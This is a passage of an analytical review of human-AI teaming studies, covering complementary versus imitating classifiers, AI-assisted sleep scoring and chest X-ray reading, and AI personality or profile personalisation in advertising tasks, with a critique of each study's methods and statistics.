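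Amin and colleagues also assume that, once the true label is fixed, the person's errors on confident cases are independent of the AI's. If the person is right on 90% of those cases, an AI that meets this assumption can agree with them on at most 90%. A model that had learned the person's systematic mistakes could agree more often, so the assumption rules out the kind of imitation that matters most here. Under this assumption, the model that agrees most often with the person on the confident cases is also the most accurate on them. The theorem therefore describes a conflict between accuracy on two kinds of case, but doesn't show that copying a person's mistakes conflicts with correcting them.

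It also doesn't show that a single model must always compromise. Two specialists and a rule for choosing between them form a single, more complicated model. A large enough network might learn to do the same, which fits Wilder and colleagues' view that the choice matters most for simple classifiers.

In a simulation of college admissions, test scores mattered more for one group of applicants and school grades for the other. Using two specialists helped most when the groups were equal in size and their admission rules were very different. But the two-specialist system had access to each applicant's group, while the single model apparently received only scores and grades, so some of the benefit may have come from this extra information.

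### Simulated decisions about dogs and objects

The other test used WoofNette, a set of photographs created by the same Purdue group. In *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024) chose five objects that people recognise easily (churches, garbage trucks, gas pumps, golf balls and parachutes) and five dog breeds that people find hard to tell apart, such as Australian and Border terriers. The set has 9,446 training images and 4,054 test images.

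In a pilot study, 206 online workers supplied 4,644 labels for 500 of the training images. The researchers used the share of workers who chose the most popular label for an image, rather than the workers' own confidence ratings, and trained a network to predict this share for the other images.

Amin and colleagues simulated people's answers from confusion matrices based on this pilot. For each decision, they drew a confidence threshold at random between 60% and 80%. For example, if 70% of workers would agree on an image, the simulated person ignores the AI half the time.

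Amin and colleagues compared several AIs. The standard AI learned from all the images equally. The imitating AI concentrated on images people were confident about, and the complementary AI on the others. The team-optimised AI minimised the team loss derived above. The last system used both the imitating and complementary AIs and gave the answer of whichever was more confident. The researchers prove that this method is nearly as good as knowing when the person is confident, but the proof assumes that the imitating AI is always the more confident of the two when the person is confident.

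The simulated people were right 65.1% of the time without an AI.

| AI | AI alone | Team | Team minus better partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% | −0.7 |
| Imitating | 61.7% | 60.7% | −4.4 |
| Complementary | 61.0% | 70.0% | +4.9 |
| Team-optimised | 65.0% | 70.9% | +5.8 |
| Two specialists, routed by confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% | −7.5 |

Amin and colleagues emphasise that the last team was the most accurate, 6.0 points ahead of the standard AI's team and 4.2 ahead of the team-optimised AI's. But it also falls short of complementarity by the widest margin in the table. A person who accepted every answer from the two specialists would have been right 82.6% of the time. Only the teams with the complementary and team-optimised AIs outperformed both partners, although neither AI was more accurate than the person.

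The team with the imitating AI was 4.4 points less accurate than the person alone. According to the formula for the benefit, this can happen only if the AI was worse than the person on the unsure cases. People came to trust the AI on easy images, and it then misled them on difficult ones. A model that imitated people equally well on easy and difficult images wouldn't do this damage, because it would mostly repeat what they already thought, as in the worked example.

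The comparison also favours the two specialists. The researchers stopped training each network at about 65% accuracy because fully trained networks are so accurate on these images that people would have little to contribute. This limit applied to each specialist separately, and each made up for the other's weaknesses, so together they were 12.8 points more accurate than the standard AI. Some of the team's improvement may therefore come from having a better AI. A fairer comparison would include a single standard AI trained to 82.6% accuracy.

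None of this depends on who the person is. The pilot workers gave only about 23 labels each, so the simulated errors were presumably those of an average worker. The measure of confidence is also pooled, so it can't represent someone who is sure of an answer that most people would reject, like A in the worked example. A dog breeder may need no help with terriers, but the complementary AI would still concentrate on them.

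### Real people on the same task

Amin and colleagues did not test live users, but Mahmood and colleagues had already done so. They randomly assigned 130 online workers to a standard AI or a complementary one, trained in much the same way, and asked each worker to label 18 images. The figures for people alone come from the earlier pilot, which used different images.

| Images | People alone | Standard AI | Team with standard AI | Complementary AI | Team with complementary AI |
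|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 82% | 63% | 86% |
| Dogs | 46% | 61% | 55% | 71% | 64% |
| All | 66% | 73% | 68% | 67% | 75% |

The complementary AI was 6 points less accurate than the standard one, but its team was 7 points more accurate than the standard AI's team and 8 points more accurate than its own better partner alone. This is clear complementarity, though the researchers had deliberately weakened the AI.

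These results give little support to the idea that disagreement on easy cases destroys trust. The complementary AI was wrong about more than a third of the objects, so it must often have contradicted people who knew the answer. If trust had fallen in proportion, people should have made less use of its advice about dogs than of the standard AI's. The complementary AI outperformed people on dogs by 25 points, and they gained 18 of those points (72%) with its help. With the standard AI, they gained 9 of 15 points (60%). This difference is well within chance, but it is in the opposite direction to the model's prediction.

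The assumption about trust has some experimental support, partly from Lu and Yin's (2021) *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. Participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates with an AI's help. People in a pilot had felt confident about the first 20 cases, and the AI agreed with the pilot's majority answer on 40%, 70% or all of them. Participants who didn't know how accurate the AI was relied on it more in the next ten cases if it had agreed more often.

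In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told participants the AI's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, which was either 50% or 80%. Reliance then depended mostly on that figure, and the level of agreement no longer mattered. A developer might therefore be able to maintain trust by telling people how accurate the AI is, without building a second model to agree with them. For a complementary AI, the developer should report accuracy on difficult cases separately, because the overall figure would make the AI look less useful than it is.

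## Clinicians who share one AI: sleep scoring and chest X-rays

Laypeople labelled the photographs of dogs and objects, which had correct answers. Clinicians who score sleep recordings or read chest X-rays are trained, but often no test can show which of them is right, so researchers measure their accuracy as agreement with other experts.

In these two experiments, professionals who shared one AI moved towards its readings, but on average they came no closer to a consensus of experts. The sleep scorers did come closer to the labels that had trained the AI, so whether their scoring improved depends on which of the two standards is used.

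### Eight sleep scorers and one AI

An arousal is a brief disruption of sleep, visible in the brain's electrical activity. Sleep clinics count arousals to help diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea, and trained scorers find them in a night's recordings of brain waves, breathing, pulse and movement. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, tested whether an AI helps scorers do this.

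The AI was a version of a neural network called DeepSleep, trained on 113 nights recorded at a hospital in Esslingen, Germany. About five professionals had scored these nights as part of their routine work, with one person scoring each night. The training labels therefore pooled the judgements of several people, but they weren't consensus labels. The researchers set the AI's threshold low so that it would miss few arousals, even though this meant more false alarms.

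Eight professional scorers, all with at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics, each scored the first part of four nights, up to 1 a.m. For two nights, they saw the AI's suggestions from the start. For the other two, they first scored alone and then revised their marks with the AI's help. In each pair, one night included explanations, such as the AI's confidence and the signals that had influenced it, and the other had suggestions only.

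The experts disagreed widely when they worked alone. In the same six hours of recordings, one marked 48 arousals and another marked 212. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.11. This figure probably makes the disagreement look worse than it was, because it covers only moments that at least two people marked and excludes the long stretches that nobody marked.

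### Two yardsticks, two verdicts

Kraft and colleagues compared the marks with two standards. The first was a consensus of the eight experts' unaided marks and the original marks from the dataset, nine sets in all. They grouped marks less than about ten seconds apart and used a version of Dawid and Skene's method to estimate which groups were real arousals. The second, the training standard, was the original marks alone.

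The table shows F1 scores, which fall with both false alarms and missed arousals. The last column gives the experts' scores after they revised their marks.

| Yardstick | Arousals in it | Experts alone | AI alone | Experts with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 76 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Training standard | 160 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Neither row shows complementarity. When scored against the consensus, the average expert performed the same with and without the AI. When scored against the training standard, all eight experts improved with the AI's help, but none matched the AI alone.

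Both standards are biased. The consensus includes each expert's own unaided marks, which favours experts working alone. The AI also used a low threshold, and a higher one would have raised its score against the consensus from 0.51 to 0.59. The training standard favours the AI, which had learned from the same group of scorers, though not from these two nights. The researchers had also picked nights on which the AI performed well.

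Kraft and colleagues decided in advance to judge performance mainly against the training standard. Their conclusion that experts do better with the AI than without it holds only against that standard. They recommend that future studies use an independent panel, which would avoid both biases.

### How the suggestions changed the experts' marks

The experts averaged 107 marks each before they saw the AI's suggestions and 154 afterwards. Of the 47 extra marks, about 30 matched the training standard, but only about 13 matched the consensus.

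The share of the experts' marks that matched the training standard also rose, from 56% to 60%. Adding marks at random could have helped the experts find more of the standard's 160 arousals, but it wouldn't have raised this share. The suggestions therefore seem to have drawn the experts towards the habits of the scorers who had trained the AI. The experts' scores against the training standard also became more alike, with their standard deviation falling from 0.09 to 0.05. The experiment had no condition in which experts reviewed their marks without the AI, so some of the change may have come from taking a second look.

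Whether one expert's score improved with the AI's help depended on the standard used. Working alone, this expert matched the consensus better than anyone else, with a score of 0.70. With the AI's help, the score fell to 0.61 against the consensus but rose from 0.49 to 0.59 against the training standard.

Kraft and colleagues conclude that, measured against the consensus, the experts couldn't reliably tell the AI's right suggestions from its wrong ones. This is a little harsh. The published counts suggest that the AI marked nearly all of the consensus arousals the experts had missed, and that the experts then added about half of them. They accepted a smaller share of the wrong suggestions, probably between a quarter and two-fifths. But there were so many wrong suggestions that accepting even this share cancelled out the benefit.

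The researchers also report that explanations improved the revised scores by about 30%, but they measured performance by dividing the team's F1 score by the AI's. The teams' own F1 scores were 0.59 with explanations and 0.52 without, a difference of 13%. The rest of the improvement comes from the AI's lower score on the night with explanations, which was 0.66 compared with 0.75 on the night without. Since every expert saw the same night in a given condition, even the 13% could be due to differences between the nights.

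### When a common standard helps

When one scorer finds 8 arousals an hour and another finds 35 in the same recordings, there is a good case for moving all scorers towards one standard. Suppose a treatment halves a patient's arousals from 30 an hour to 15. A scorer who always marks 20% too many would report 36 and then 18, which still shows the improvement. But if an accurate scorer handled the first night and someone who marks twice as many as they should handled the second, both counts would be 30 and the treatment would seem to have failed. An AI that makes scorers more consistent could prevent this even if its standard were somewhat wrong.

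A shared bias does more harm when a clinic makes a diagnosis by comparing a single count with a fixed cut-off. If everyone marks too many arousals, too many patients will receive the diagnosis, and a second opinion from a colleague who uses the same AI may not reveal the mistake. The majority vote in the worked example was accurate only because the three annotators had different weaknesses.

So it matters whose standard the AI spreads. In this study the standard came from about five people at one hospital, and it may not match the profession's written rules. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine requires an arousal to be visible in the brain's electrical activity, but the AI seemed to rely most on breathing and pulse. This is uncertain, because the method used to explain the AI's decisions can distort the importance of some signals. One expert also noticed that the AI marked arousals while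 the patient was awake. Kraft and colleagues suggest that experts should agree on a standard before clinics use such systems widely.

A common standard can also eliminate a correct minority reading, and this loss doesn't show up when accuracy is measured against the consensus. The procedure used here discards any mark that no second scorer made at about the same time. If one expert correctly spots an arousal that the other eight miss, the mark counts as a false alarm, and an AI that persuaded the expert to remove it would appear to have improved the expert's accuracy.

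The experts rarely deleted marks. When they revised their marks without explanations, only one of the eight deleted any, and with explanations half deleted none. The minority judgements most at risk were therefore those of cautious scorers who thought that nothing had happened.

Unusual marks are more likely to be lost if the AI's suggestions are visible from the start. On one of the nights, an expert checked only the moments the AI had flagged and finished in five minutes, compared with a median of 18. Anyone who works this way will miss every arousal that the AI missed. Six of the eight experts still preferred to see the suggestions from the start.

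### An independent panel for chest X-rays

A larger experiment used the kind of panel that the sleep study lacked. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first issued in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI called CheXpert. The radiologists gave a probability that each abnormality was present. Sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never used.

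Five experienced chest radiologists from another hospital set the standard by reading all 324 cases. Agarwal and colleagues averaged the five probabilities for each abnormality and counted it as present if the average was above 50%. This gives a confident minority more influence than a majority vote would. If three experts put the probability at 40% and two put it at 90%, the average is 60%, so the abnormality counts as present even though most of the panel thought it was probably absent. A lone expert can still be overruled. If one is certain the abnormality is present and the other four say 30%, the average is 44%.

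The researchers acknowledge that their standard isn't the ground truth. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors tend to order it only for patients whose X-rays already look suspicious. The researchers argue that patients would probably benefit if diagnoses came closer to the average opinion of several specialists, which is reasonable unless the specialists make the same mistakes. The main results were similar with other standards, including one based on the readings of the other participants.

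The AI matched the panel better than 78% of the radiologists did. As in the sleep study, the AI's predictions moved the experts closer to the AI but, on average, no closer to the panel. The average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's fell by 18%. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

The average conceals effects in opposite directions. The AI's predictions helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when it was unsure. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists weighed the two sources of evidence:

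log-odds with the AI = 0.88 × (own log-odds) + 0.26 × (log-odds from the AI's evidence)

If an undecided radiologist receives evidence from the AI that favours an abnormality by 9 to 1, this formula gives odds of about 1.8 to 1, so the radiologist ends up 64% sure instead of 90%. The weight of 0.26 is close to the one that Kong and colleagues estimated for online workers. Open distrust probably doesn't explain the low weight, because only 16% of the radiologists who answered a survey considered the AI inaccurate.

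The AI's advice did harm because the radiologists treated its reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. They also gave the AI too little weight, but that alone would only have made its advice less useful.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case, given how the radiologists actually behaved. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the best policy leaves nearly all cases to the AI if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If the cost is high enough, radiologists take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. This is a form of learning to defer, but it uses one rule for all radiologists.

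EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports similar results for four commercial tools, which saved some radiologists 6 to 17 seconds per case but did not improve accuracy and led to more false positives.

### Who gains from the AI

A hospital would want to know which clinicians an AI helps and which it harms. In the chest X-ray experiment, 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) looks for ways to predict who would benefit, using data from 140 of the participants on 15 abnormalities.

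Error was the difference between a radiologist's probability and the panel's average, on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all the abnormalities, the AI's effect ranged from an increase in error of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4. That range is about a third of the gap between the best and worst radiologists working alone. For the broadest question, whether the X-ray was abnormal, the effect ranged from an increase of 8.9 points to a decrease of 5.6.

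Some of this variation is noise, because most radiologists read only 30 cases with the AI and 30 without. Yu and colleagues allowed for this by moving each radiologist's estimated effect towards the group average, shifting less certain estimates more. The remaining differences were substantial.

Years in the job, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools didn't predict which radiologists would benefit from the AI, either separately or together. The radiologists' accuracy without the AI wasn't a reliable predictor either.

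This last result depends on measuring radiologists' skill and improvement on separate cases, a precaution that any attempt to personalise an AI would need. A radiologist who has an unlucky run of cases without the AI will look weak, and will probably do better on the next set whatever help they receive. If researchers use the same unaided cases to measure both skill and improvement, weak radiologists will seem to benefit most. When Yu and colleagues deliberately did this, they found a strong relationship between skill and improvement, but it was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases.

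Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed the data on all 227 radiologists and reached a partly different conclusion. Martin considered both accuracy and miscalibration, the gap between a person's average confidence and their accuracy. Radiologists who were less accurate without the AI improved more with it, and so did those who judged their own accuracy better. If less accurate radiologists also tend to misjudge their accuracy, the two effects would partly cancel out in an analysis of accuracy alone, which might explain why Yu and colleagues found no reliable relationship.

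Yu and colleagues found that the AI's accuracy on a case mattered much more than any radiologist characteristic they examined. When the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the panel's, seeing it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, which was rare, seeing it raised their error by 17 points, even though they gave the AI too little weight overall.

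### One AI for scorers with opposite habits

The sleep study and the X-ray experiment show what can happen when many clinicians share an AI trained on pooled labels, but not whether a personal AI would have done better, because neither compares the two. The pooled labels also weren't consensus labels in the strict sense. The sleep model learned from one person's marks for each night, and CheXpert learned from labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports.

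Yu and colleagues call for individualised approaches but don't test one. They suggest measuring how each radiologist responds to the AI on a representative set of cases before deciding whether to give them the AI. Everyone who used it would still receive the same predictions.

The sleep study gives an example of what a personal system might change. Working alone, one expert marked 48 arousals, fewer than either the training standard or the consensus, and another marked 212, more than either. The AI suggested additional arousals to both experts. The first ended up with 132 marks and came closer to both the training standard and the consensus. The second ended up with 311, nearly twice as many as the training standard and four times as many as the consensus. The second expert told the researchers that the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly, but only about a third of its suggestions matched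 the consensus.

A profile-aware system could show the cautious expert arousals they probably missed and prompt the other to reconsider their least plausible marks. It would need far less data than a ten-class confusion matrix, because a few hours of scoring are enough to distinguish someone who marks 48 arousals from someone who marks 212. The developer would still have to choose a standard first, because the choice could reverse the system's advice. An expert who marks 120 arousals in these recordings has marked too many by the consensus but too few by the training standard.

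## Writing advertisements with personalised language models

The clinicians in the sleep and X-ray studies all worked with the same AI. Two advertising experiments varied the AI from person to person, but they personalised it with facts such as personality and work experience, and used none of the person's past labels or mistakes. There is no single correct advertisement, so a developer can't draw up a confusion matrix for a copywriter. Both experiments changed only the language model's prompt (the written instructions it receives before a conversation), not the model itself.

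Both sets of researchers conclude that personalisation can improve people's work. In one experiment, however, another person's profile helped about as much as the participant's own, so the benefit may have depended little on knowing the individual.

### Random pairs of personalities

Psychologists often describe personality with five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*, measured these traits in 1,258 US participants with a ten-question survey. They then gave each participant a GPT-4o partner with a random personality. For each trait, the prompt was equally likely to describe someone high or low in it.

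Each pair had 40 minutes to make online ads for a real think tank's annual report. The partners could chat, edit the text and choose or generate images, but only the human could submit an ad. Participants didn't find out whether their partner was a person or an AI until the end. The pairs produced 7,266 ads, and about 1,200 other people rated the text, the image and how likely they were to click, each on a seven-point scale.

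These were the statistically significant effects on the ratings, together with any effects of the same pairings on the number of ads.

| Person high in | AI high in | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Extraversion | Better text |
| Conscientiousness | Conscientiousness | Better text |
| Openness | Conscientiousness | Better text |
| Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Better text, fewer ads |
| Conscientiousness | Openness | Better images |
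| Openness | Agreeableness | Better images, worse text |
| Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Worse text and images, clicks less likely |
| Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Worse text, clicks less likely |
| Neuroticism | Conscientiousness | Clicks less likely |
| Agreeableness | Extraversion | Worse text |
| Agreeableness | Openness | Worse images, more ads |

The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026. MIT Sloan's press release, *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026), lists the first three pairings in the table as the best. It lists extraverted people with conscientious AI, conscientious people with agreeable AI, and neurotic people with conscientious AI among the worst.

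"Better" here means that an AI trait helps people who are high in a human trait more than people who are low in it. Conscientious AI reduced text quality on average, so a positive result for conscientious people could just mean that it harmed their text less. If it lowers text quality by 0.3 points for the least conscientious person and the pairing effect is +0.4, the most conscientious person gains 0.1, but someone halfway between them still loses 0.1.

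Some of the effects are probably due to chance. With 25 pairings and three ratings there were 75 tests, about four of which should be significant by chance. Ju and Aral found 15, so some are likely to be real, but it is hard to tell which. The 2025 version also treats ads by the same participant as independent, although each person made about six ads with the same AI. If the ratings of two ads made by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the standard errors should be about 1.6 times as large, and a result with p = 0.05 would have p = 0.2.

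The effects on teamwork look weaker still. In the 2025 version, neurotic AI improved communication and coordination for agreeable people and worsened them for conscientious people, according to a survey of the participants. In Ju and Aral's published version, none of the teamwork effects remains statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The experiment also can't show whether choosing a personality for each user works better than giving everyone the same one, which is the comparison a developer would most want. Every AI was high or low in every trait, so there was no ordinary assistant to compare with, and the researchers didn't deliberately match users with personalities.

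### What happened on X

The researchers ran 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they received nearly 5 million impressions. Some came from pairs of humans in another part of the experiment. According to MIT Sloan, better text increased the click-through rate by about 7% and cut the cost of a click by about 30 cents. These differences show that the ratings measured something useful to an advertiser, but they aren't an effect of personality pairing.

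The 2025 version also tested the pairings directly, after adjusting for the ratings. Neurotic AI lowered click-through rates for conscientious people and raised them for neurotic people, although neither pairing had stood out in the ratings. Open people paired with conscientious AI, one of the three pairings the press release recommends, made ads that led readers to view less of the report. The published version moves these tests to an appendix.

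So the press release overstates the findings when it presents the study as evidence that personalisation improves business performance. Ju and Aral also declare a commercial interest in the result, as founders of Pairium, a company that offers AI personalisation services.

### Giving the AI a profile of its user

The second experiment gave the AI information about the user instead of a personality. Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025), in *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, recruited 331 online workers with experience in marketing, product management or design. The participants took tests of personality, mood, reasoning, emotional intelligence and creativity. An AI then interviewed them about their marketing experience and how they liked to work. GPT-4o condensed all this into two summaries of about 200 words.

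Each participant then wrote a campaign of 300 to 400 words for a fictional company selling lab-grown steak, with GPT-4o as an assistant. The assistant had no profile for 116 people, the person's own profile for 114, and another participant's profile for 101. Kelley and colleagues call the last condition "partial personalization". A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the campaigns from 1 to 10, and the researchers repeated the scoring with other models and instructions.

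| How the campaigns were scored | Gain with own profile | Gain with someone else's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, main instructions | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Average of four other small models | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Average of three larger models | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini, different instructions | 0.50 | 0.44 |

In the main analysis, the participant's own profile raised the score by roughly 0.4 standard deviations compared with the assistant without a profile. Each gain over that baseline has a standard error of about 0.2. The participant's own profile was only 0.03 points better than someone else's, with a margin of error of about 0.4 either way. The experiment found little sign that having the right profile matters, but it was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

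Kelley and colleagues give a different impression in their main text, where they report a significant gain of 2.4 points with the right profile and a non-significant gain of 1.4 points with the wrong one. Those figures come from a model in which the gain depends on how many marketing skills a person has. They are estimates for a person with no marketing skills, although every participant had at least four.

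Two hundred managers, consultants and market researchers compared pairs of campaigns, drawn from 100 that participants had written with a language model given either their own profile or none. These human judges leaned towards the personalised campaigns, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). Their rankings correlated at 0.72 with those of the AI judge, so the smaller sample may explain the weaker result.

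### The comparison with AI alone

Writing a campaign is a creation task, the kind on which teams did relatively well in the 2024 meta-analysis. As Kelley and colleagues say, their personalised teams went beyond what the AI could have produced alone, but only in originality, not in quality. When the AI wrote 100 campaigns without a human partner, all of them scored 8 out of 10 for quality. Only the top third of the human-AI campaigns scored 8, and the bottom third scored less than 7.

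The researchers measured creativity by how far a campaign's themes were from those of the average campaign. The AI alone scored 32, and teams with the right profile scored 52. However, teams without a profile scored 54 and teams with someone else's profile scored 57, so personalisation didn't make campaigns more original on average. It did so only among the campaigns that scored 8, where the right profile added 20 points to creativity and the wrong one added 15. This comparison is hard to interpret because the profiles also affected which campaigns scored 8.

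No participants worked alone, because the researchers thought the task would be too difficult without help. The experiment therefore can't establish complementarity.

### Better communication, or more of the AI's text?

Kelley and colleagues think a profile gives the AI and the user common ground, so each spends less of the conversation working out what the other needs. The transcripts fit this account. Assistants with a profile asked fewer questions and supplied more finished material, and their users sent about two fewer messages in conversations that averaged about six. The assistant without a profile moved towards this style only later in the conversation.

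The researchers also traced the gain in quality to improved "attention" and "reasoning" in a statistical analysis, and found no sign that greater trust in the AI was responsible. But their measure of reasoning consists of users' opinions of the assistant, including whether they would recommend it. Users might have praised the assistant because they had written a good campaign.

A simpler explanation is that people with a personalised assistant kept more of its text. About 65% of the words in their final campaigns differed from the assistant's suggestion, compared with 81% for people whose assistant had no profile. Since the AI scored 8 by itself, keeping more of its work would tend to raise a participant's score. If this explanation is right, telling the assistant to ask fewer questions and produce a draft sooner might have worked just as well as giving it a profile.

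The wrong profiles were also similar to the participants' own, scoring 0.88 on average on a measure where 1 means that two texts have the same meaning. All the participants had experience in related fields, so a stranger's profile may have effectively described a typical marketing worker. In that case, the AI benefited from something closer to a pooled model of its users than to a personal one.

*UXBench Pro* (2026) uses a similar control to separate the effect of a good match from the effect of having any profile at all. Evaluators preferred the unpersonalised response in 62.5% of comparisons when they couldn't see the user's profile, and still preferred it in 54.8% when they could. Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of this change, so the match accounted for only a little over half of the effect.

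### Similar or different personalities

In Ju and Aral's experiment, pairing people with an AI that matched them on conscientiousness or extraversion improved the text, and no match on the same trait significantly reduced any rating. But neurotic AI helped agreeable people, and conscientious AI helped open people while hindering extraverted ones. The results don't support a general rule for whether an AI partner's personality should be similar to or different from the person's.

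There seems to be no independent replication yet. *Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) lists follow-up papers on personality pairing, but these analyse records from the same experiments. *Enhancing Human-Ai Collaboration* (Jha and Jasim, 2026) describes an experiment on personality and creative work but doesn't yet report results.

Most of the other studies measure how much people like the AI, and their results are mixed.

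- Rahman and Desai (2025), in *Vibe Check*, asked 150 people to plan a trip with an AI that was low, medium or high in all five traits. People gave better ratings to an AI whose personality was closer to their own. They also preferred the medium AI, which was probably the closest match for most of them, so the two effects are hard to separate.
- UX Magazine's *your users know its a machine* describes an experiment by Castiello and colleagues in which 64% of participants felt closer to an AI that mirrored their personality than to one with the opposite personality. The researchers couldn't predict who would prefer the opposite.
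- *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) found that tailoring messages about exercise to personality made no difference to how 90 people rated individual messages, though people who saw more of the tailored messages differed in their overall impressions.

The largest of these studies found little benefit from similar personalities. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people in the UK discuss a controversial topic with an introverted or extraverted AI. Introverts rated the introverted AI lower than extraverts did, the opposite of what we would expect if people preferred similar personalities. Sharing the person's opinion had a much stronger effect. People found an AI that agreed with them more competent, trustworthy and persuasive, but they changed their own opinions more after talking to one that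 disagreed. This resembles the advice experiment, in which the less popular aids changed more answers, although an AI that already agrees with someone also has less room to change their mind.

Personalising a model by prompt has done little to improve performance on tasks with a clear measure of success. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), showing GPT-6 Astra the profiles of simulated users made those users more satisfied, but the model didn't complete more of their computer tasks. *Scientific Agents* (2026) tested a related idea by giving an AI the profile of a relevant profession before it answered scientific questions. Across nine sets of questions, accuracy changed by −0.6 points (confidence interval −1.5 to +0.2). A profile from an unrelated field did about as well.

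### A profile without a record of mistakes

These experiments provide little evidence about whether consensus labels harm teams. L2CU's profiles describe which mistakes people make, whereas a personality test or an interview gives only indirect evidence of them. Nobody trained a new model on individual judgements either, so the gains can't show what such training would add. A profile could help by reducing the number of unnecessary questions the AI asks, even if it contained no information about the user's weaknesses.

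Copywriters can have consistent weaknesses even though there is no single correct ad. One may write clear text but choose dull images, and another may do the opposite. To test the claim more directly, researchers could ask people to make several ads without help, have others rate the text and images separately, and tell the AI which part each person does badly. A control group would work with an AI that had somebody else's ratings. If people made better ads when the AI had their own ratings, knowing their weaknesses would have helped.
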